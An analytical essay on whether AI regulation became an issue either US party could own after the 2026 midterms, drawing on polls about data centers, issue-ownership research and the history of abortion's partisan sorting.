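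People's stated reasons for opposing data centers suggest that AI explains some of the opposition, but probably not most of it. In TrueDot's survey, the most common worry was higher electricity bills, named by 23 percent of voters, while 15 percent named harms from AI, 15 percent strain on the power grid and 13 percent water use. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (Salata Institute, 2026) describes an April poll in which effects on community life mattered more than bills. The main reason differed between the two polls, but it was not AI in either.

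Echelon Insights came closer to isolating the effect of AI by asking about two kinds of data center. Sixty-two percent of voters opposed a data center in their community that would power AI, and 53 percent opposed one for digital services such as searches and video streaming. Mentioning AI raised opposition by 9 points, but most of the opposition existed without it.

Some people also support AI development but not a data center near their home. In the CNBC poll, nearly 55 percent of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, but only 29 percent would support a data center within 10 miles of their home. At least a quarter of MAGA supporters therefore held this position.

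There is some evidence for a shared cause. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued at the Newsweek webinar that wider anxieties about AI shaped how people saw data centers, and Mills reported that Buchanan's focus groups had described the facilities as "soulless". *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reported that 53 percent of Americans in an AP-NORC poll were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 percent a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase.

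Resentment of politicians is perhaps the most plausible connection between the data center issue and distrust of both parties on AI. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent said "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23 percent who cited the data centers themselves. Voters in Wilmington overruled their council on a project that had reportedly already fallen through. People who feel ignored might well trust neither party on AI, but their complaint could be about a zoning decision and have little to do with how Democrats or Republicans would govern the technology.

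## Whether AI is an unclaimed issue

Americans have long associated some issues with one party, such as health care with Democrats and defence with Republicans. Political scientists call such a lasting reputation issue ownership. An issue is unclaimed if neither party has that reputation. At first sight, AI seems to be unclaimed, because 43 percent of voters in the exit poll trusted neither party on it.

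In *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, Petrocik (1996) used issue ownership to argue that candidates talk most about problems on which their own party has the better reputation. If this works, more voters have those problems in mind when they vote, and more of them choose that party. In presidential elections from 1960 to 1992, candidates emphasised different problems, and the problems voters worried about helped explain their choices beyond the usual predictors.

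Parties' reputations on issues can change. Jane Green and Will Jennings collected 10,920 survey results from five countries for *Three Concepts of Issue Competence* and found no issue that Democrats clearly and stably owned between 1980 and 2013. The Democrats' best-rated issue was welfare and housing at first, then the environment from about 2000. The Republican reputation on defence had weakened considerably by 2010. These shifts took years, so a party can lead on AI in an October poll without owning the issue. To own it, the party would have to keep its lead even when it was generally unpopular.

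### What kind of issue AI is

*Spatial Models of Party Competition* (Stokes, 1963) distinguishes valence issues from position issues. On a valence issue, such as corruption, nearly everyone wants the same result, and the parties compete to look more likely to deliver it. On a position issue, voters want different policies. Stokes counted the prohibition of alcohol as a position issue.

Voters can agree on a goal but disagree about policy. *Party strategies* (Magyar, Wagner and Zur, 2023) gives the economy as an example. All voters want a strong one, but they disagree about taxes and benefits. Similarly, hardly anyone wants AI to cause a disaster, but people disagree about whether the government should regulate it. A voter asked which party would "handle" AI could therefore answer "neither" because both parties seem incompetent or because both seem to want the wrong policy.

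The difference matters to a party that wants to claim the issue, because events can largely determine which party gains on a valence issue. Petrocik, Benoit and Hansen (2003), in *Issue Ownership and Presidential Campaigning, 1952-2000*, note that no party automatically owns issues such as the state of the economy. Candidates gain when events let them take credit or blame their opponents. If AI caused a serious accident or a wave of layoffs in 2027, Democrats could blame a Republican president who had argued against regulation, but they would control Congress by then and might share the blame.

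On a position issue, a party's good reputation helps it only with voters who want the same policy as the party. Someone who opposes tax cuts has no reason to reward the party that is best at cutting taxes. Likewise, voters who want AI development to slow down would not support a party for being good at speeding it up.

Position issues also give parties a reason to move towards each other. Suppose every voter has a preferred amount of AI regulation and votes for the party closest to it. If voters are ranked by the amount they want, a party that adopts the middle voter's position cannot lose to a rival on either side, because at least half of the voters are closer to that party than to the rival. If 64 percent of voters want regulation, the middle voter does too, so both parties should end up promising it and then compete over who would do it better.

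This model goes back to the economist Anthony Downs, and its assumptions often fail. Magyar and colleagues list several conditions that keep parties' positions apart, and at least two apply to AI. Voters are unsure where the parties stand, and some politicians care about the policy itself as well as winning.

### The argument that either party could claim AI

The argument that AI is open to either party depends on four premises:

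1. Many voters trust neither party on AI.
2. Those voters want broadly the same policy.
3. Enough of them would change their vote to get it.
4. A party could credibly promise that policy without dividing its own supporters and donors.

The argument works only if all four are true. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be only 41 percent.

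The exit poll supports the claim that many voters trust neither party on AI. But some of these voters distrust politics as a whole, and a promise about AI is unlikely to win over someone who expects politicians to break their promises. This general distrust explains part of the 43 percent, but not most of the "neither" answers in the autumn polls, where most people who chose neither party on AI chose one on immigration.

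Nearly all the "neither" voters already backed one of the two parties for the House, which limits what either party can gain from them. If a Democratic voter comes to trust Democrats on AI, the party gains no extra vote, although it may be less likely to lose that voter later. To gain votes, a party has to win over people who backed the other party or stayed home.

### How much voters agree

In three polls from autumn 2026, large majorities wanted tighter control of AI or thought it was developing too fast. Seventy-one percent of registered voters told Quinnipiac University that they preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Rasmussen Reports found that 64 percent of likely voters thought the government needed to regulate AI, up from 61 percent in March, a rise within the margin of error. Another 26 percent wanted to leave AI to the free market, and 10 percent were unsure.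 AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported in October that 64 percent of Americans thought so.

The three questions differ too much for one leading phrase to explain all the results. None of the pollsters campaigns for AI rules, unlike the sponsors of several other surveys on the subject.

These figures describe all voters or all adults, but the argument is about people who trust neither party. If Quinnipiac's 71 percent and CNN's 43 percent applied to the same electorate, the two groups would overlap by at least 14 points, so at least about a third of the "neither" voters would want stricter guardrails. With Rasmussen's 64 percent, the minimum falls to about a sixth. The real share is probably much higher, since there is no obvious reason "neither" voters would favor unregulated AI more than other voters do.

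The agreement is also vague. Rasmussen's respondents chose between regulation and the free market, so someone who wanted companies to publish safety plans would have given the same answer as someone who wanted to ban superintelligence. "Stricter" guardrails could mean stricter than Trump's lenient policy or stricter than California's law. And someone can think AI is developing too fast without wanting the government to slow it down.

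People who want more oversight don't agree on the details either. Mills reported that at the post-election Newsweek webinar, Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, called for product liability rules and a federal agency to evaluate AI systems before release. He did not want Congress to go issue by issue, starting with children. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thought existing liability law could address some specific harms but not existential risk, and pointed to pre-release testing and incident reporting as further safeguards. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, suggested worker training and possible rules on AI-related layoffs, but admitted that it would be hard to tell when automation had eliminated someone's job.

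A detailed bill could therefore have less support than the general idea. If three in ten of the 71 percent in Quinnipiac's poll objected to a particular bill, a majority would no longer support it. A drawback such as slower economic growth could easily lead that many to object.

One argument for the premise is that voters seldom compare bills, so a candidate can campaign on a general direction, such as "I will make AI companies test their products." Agreement at this level is probably enough to win an election on AI if voters care about it, but not to keep a coalition together once Congress has to write the law.

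### Whether AI would change votes

A party gains little from a good reputation on an issue that voters consider unimportant. *Issue Salience, Issue Ownership and Issue-Based Vote Choice* (Bélanger and Meguid, 2005) tested this with surveys from the 1997 and 2000 Canadian elections. Respondents rated how important each issue was to them personally and named the party they thought would handle it best. Partisans tend to name their own party on every issue, so the analysis of each party's vote left out people who already identified with that party.

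The 1997 data covered five parties and five issues, or 25 combinations. Among voters who did not call an issue very important, a party's reputation on it had a statistically significant effect on the vote in 10 of the 25. Among those who did, it had a significant effect of the expected kind in 15. In the 2000 data, the figures were 9 and 18 out of 30 combinations.

The importance of an issue to a voter could make little difference to their vote. In one of the paper's examples, a voter wanted to keep social programs and considered the Reform Party the best on them. The predicted chance that the voter would choose Reform was 70.5 percent if the issue was not very important to them and 72.1 percent if it was.

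The closest parallel to AI is crime in 1997. Almost a third of respondents did not name a best party on crime, and reputation on crime had no significant effect on the vote for three of the five parties. Bélanger and Meguid considered this consistent with their theory, because voters can't reward a party for owning an issue if they don't think any party owns it. By the same reasoning, party reputation on AI probably moved few votes in 2026. It could move more later if one party became the obvious choice on the issue.

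The main evidence that voters would not switch over AI is the post-election finding that only 1 percent named it as what drove their vote. But the Canadian surveys asked people to rate each issue rather than pick one, and 84 percent called job creation very important in 1997. A fairer figure to compare with that 84 percent is the 23 percent of voters in NBC's 2026 exit poll who called AI and data centers a crucial factor.

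A rough calculation shows how many votes might be available. If supporters of both parties answered "neither" equally often, about 24 percent of all voters backed a Democrat for the House and trusted neither party on AI. Assume that 71 percent of them wanted stricter guardrails, that 23 percent considered the subject crucial, and that the two were unrelated:

0.24 × 0.71 × 0.23 = 0.039.

Republicans could then hope to attract about 4 percent of the electorate from the Democrats by promising stricter rules. The same calculation for Democrats starts from the 19 percent who backed a Republican and gives about 3 percent. If a party won over one in ten of these voters, the margin between the parties would change by 0.6 to 0.8 points, which could decide a few very close races. If the 1 percent figure is used instead of the 23 percent, even winning over all of these voters would change the margin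 by less than half a point.

A party would gain even less if its opponent made the same promise. According to Mamo, Republican Governor Greg Abbott of Texas and Democratic Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost his race and Shapiro won his.

So the premise that voters would switch is the weakest of the four, at least for 2026. It could become stronger by 2028 if AI affected more people's jobs or caused a serious accident.

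### Whether a party could make the promise

Some Democrats knew that regulation was popular and still avoided the subject. *Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate* (Goddard, 2026) quoted a September Politico report that consultants were privately telling candidates in battleground races not to talk about AI regulation. The consultants feared that technology groups would spend heavily against anyone who did. The advice came from strategists in three of the most important House races.

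The industry's poor record in November made the threat look weaker. But a candidate facing a primary in 2028 could still reasonably fear it, since Alex Bores lost his primary after the industry spent millions against him.

AI industry donations to both parties also make the parties' promises to regulate AI less credible. Penniman summarised the message of some industry leaders as "You can regulate us", but not too much, and expected them to work with both parties to limit regulation. Voters who know that a party takes AI money may doubt that it will write strict rules, even if it intends to.

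Trump is the bigger obstacle for Republicans. Their voters mostly rank safety above innovation, and many are undecided about his AI policy, so a promise of stricter rules might not divide them much. But Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029, so a Republican who promises such rules before then has to explain why Trump would sign them. The party's next presidential nominee will have more freedom to change course.

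Democrats are more likely to divide over data centers than over safety testing. A national ban on building data centers would please many of their voters but upset people in places that want the investment. Mamo opposed such a ban and said parts of the country were looking for economic development. Requiring safety tests for a few large AI companies would not create this conflict between regions, though it could still upset donors.

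Democrats can also make their promise more believable by using their new majorities in Congress to pass a bill. If Trump vetoes it, voters will see a clear difference between the parties. But Democrats would first have to agree on what the bill should do.

### Whether Democrats already own the issue

Democrats led on AI in most of the last polls before the election, so perhaps they had begun to claim it. Quinnipiac's results for all seven issues show how much of that lead was about AI:

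| Issue | Democrats | Republicans | Democratic lead | Democrats' share of those who chose a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 55% | 31% | 24 points | 64% |
| AI | 42% | 29% | 13 points | 59% |
| Cost of living | 49% | 36% | 13 points | 58% |
| Corruption in government | 45% | 33% | 12 points | 58% |
| International conflicts | 48% | 40% | 8 points | 55% |
| The economy | 48% | 42% | 6 points | 53% |
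| Immigration | 47% | 44% | 3 points | 52% |

The Democrats' average lead on the six other issues was 11 points, compared with 13 on AI. Most of the AI lead could therefore have come from a general preference for Democrats that autumn. *Three Concepts of Issue Competence* shows that over decades, voters' ratings of a party have tended to rise and fall together on many issues. After the currency crisis of 1992 damaged the British Conservatives' reputation for managing the economy, their ratings fell on other issues too.

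Independents also sided with Democrats on AI in Quinnipiac's poll, even though the vast majority of them disapproved of congressional Democrats' performance. Their preference looks more like a reaction against Republicans than admiration for the Democrats' AI policy.

The Democratic claim has some support. Among voters who chose a party, Democrats did better on AI than on any other issue except health care, a longtime strength of theirs. But AI had been their worst issue in the New York Times/Siena poll two weeks earlier. The results differ too much between polls to show that Democrats have a settled reputation on AI.

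In *No more permanent coalitions*, Gonzales (2026) warned against treating the midterms as a lasting realignment. In the exit polls, voters without a college degree backed Trump by 13 points in 2024 and Republican candidates by only 1 point in 2026. If the Democratic lead on AI came mainly from this general swing toward the party, it could disappear just as quickly.

### What happened with abortion

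People could also divide by party over AI, as they did over abortion, with those who want strict rules in one party and those who want few rules in the other. Neither party would then win the issue outright, but AI would be claimed in the sense that each party owned one side of it.

Adams (1997), in *Abortion*, traced how this happened. In 1973, when Roe v. Wade established a constitutional right to abortion, each party contained many people on both sides. Adams calculated the share of each party's votes that were pro-choice across 176 House and Senate votes on abortion from 1973 to 1994. Up to 1979, Republicans in the Senate split in about the same proportion as Democrats in the House. By 1994, more than 80 percent of Democratic votes were pro-choice and about the same share of Republican votes were pro-life.

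Few members of Congress had changed their minds. Most voted the same way on abortion more than 90 percent of the time throughout their careers. Adams thought it more plausible that the parties changed as new members replaced old ones. If pro-life Republicans were one percentage point more likely to win than pro-choice ones, and the opposite was true for Democrats, this would affect only about five of the roughly 470 seats contested every two years, but the effect would build up over many elections.

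Voters changed later. In surveys of about 30,000 people between 1972 and 1994, Adams found that Republican voters were, on average, more pro-choice than Democratic voters until the late 1980s. The table shows the Democratic lead in the presidential vote within each group, with Republican leads as negative numbers.

| View of abortion | 1968 | 1980 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-life | +5.3 | +6.5 | −18.6 |
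| Moderate | −6.8 | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Pro-choice | −10.9 | −1.8 | +29.7 |

Overall opinion on abortion hardly changed during this period, which suggests that people changed parties to fit their views. The order of events suggests that politicians moved first. If Democrats in Congress had been following their voters, they should have become less pro-choice, but they became more so. Adams had only about twenty yearly observations, too few for formal tests of cause and effect. *Abortion Opinion and Partisan Choice* (Erikson 2024) later used repeated interviews with the same people. It found that among ideologically engaged voters, especially women, views on abortion led to a change of party more often than party led to a change of views.

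AI in 2026 resembled abortion in the 1970s in that each party's politicians were divided and voters in both parties wanted similar things. There was also a similar mismatch between politicians and voters over data centers. Republicans in Congress mostly supported them, while most Republican voters opposed having one nearby. Adams argued that on an important issue, such a mismatch eventually ends because either the politicians change or some of the voters change their party or their minds.

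But views on AI are much less settled than views on abortion. Opposition to nearby data centers, for example, grew quickly during 2026. People whose opinions change this fast may adopt their party's position instead of leaving the party, and AI would then divide voters by party sooner than abortion did.

To reshape the parties, an issue also has to be easy to understand and stay important for years. A nearby data center is easier to understand than a rule about testing AI models, so if AI divides voters by party, it may do so over data centers first.

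Campaign money may slow the process. In the Republican primaries of the 1980s, pro-life groups worked against pro-choice candidates, which helped make the party more uniform. The two largest AI networks support candidates in both parties. If they succeed, each party will keep members who want strict rules and members who want light ones.

Voters favor regulation over the free market by 64 to 26 percent, so a party that openly opposed all regulation would start well behind. Trump has come close to that position, but other Republicans have a good reason not to follow him. The parties may eventually split over AI as completely as they have over abortion, but on the timescale Adams described, that split would not be complete by 2028.

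### What the parties have said since the election

Democrats began to present AI as their issue before the midterms. In late October, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* that the party was turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry for the next presidential election.

On 1 December, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, went further in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), arguing that voters had backed AI guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. The polls support the claim that voters want guardrails, but the election results are weaker evidence of this. The local ballot measures were about data centers, not safety rules for AI, and opposition to Trump could explain many of the votes for Democrats. Mamo, who is on the same side,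 was wary of treating some of the opposition to data centers as a national mandate.

Other Democrats were still working out what to offer. ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reported ten days after the election that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that had attacked Republicans over AI during the campaign, was looking for ways to meet voters' concerns about AI before 2028. On jobs, Mamo admitted at the webinar, "I don't think we have a robust policy response set of answers yet". This is a serious gap for a party that wants to win on AI, because he had heard younger union members in Michigan worry about careers they were only beginning.

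The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that voters wanted action on AI even though few had voted because of it. When pollsters asked after the election which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. The pollsters assumed a crackdown in their question, so the results probably exaggerate the demand for one.

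Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, wrote *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely* for the same series of articles as Trahan, in the AI publication Transformer. Both members presented their party as the one that could make AI safe, although Moran combined safety with winning a race and Trahan emphasised rules. This is closer to competition over a shared goal than to the division over abortion.

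Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that had voted to restrict data centers. Votes in the new Congress will be a better test of whether the parties themselves are dividing. If nearly all Democrats support a safety bill and nearly all Republicans oppose it, voters will find it much easier to tell the parties apart on AI than they did in 2026.
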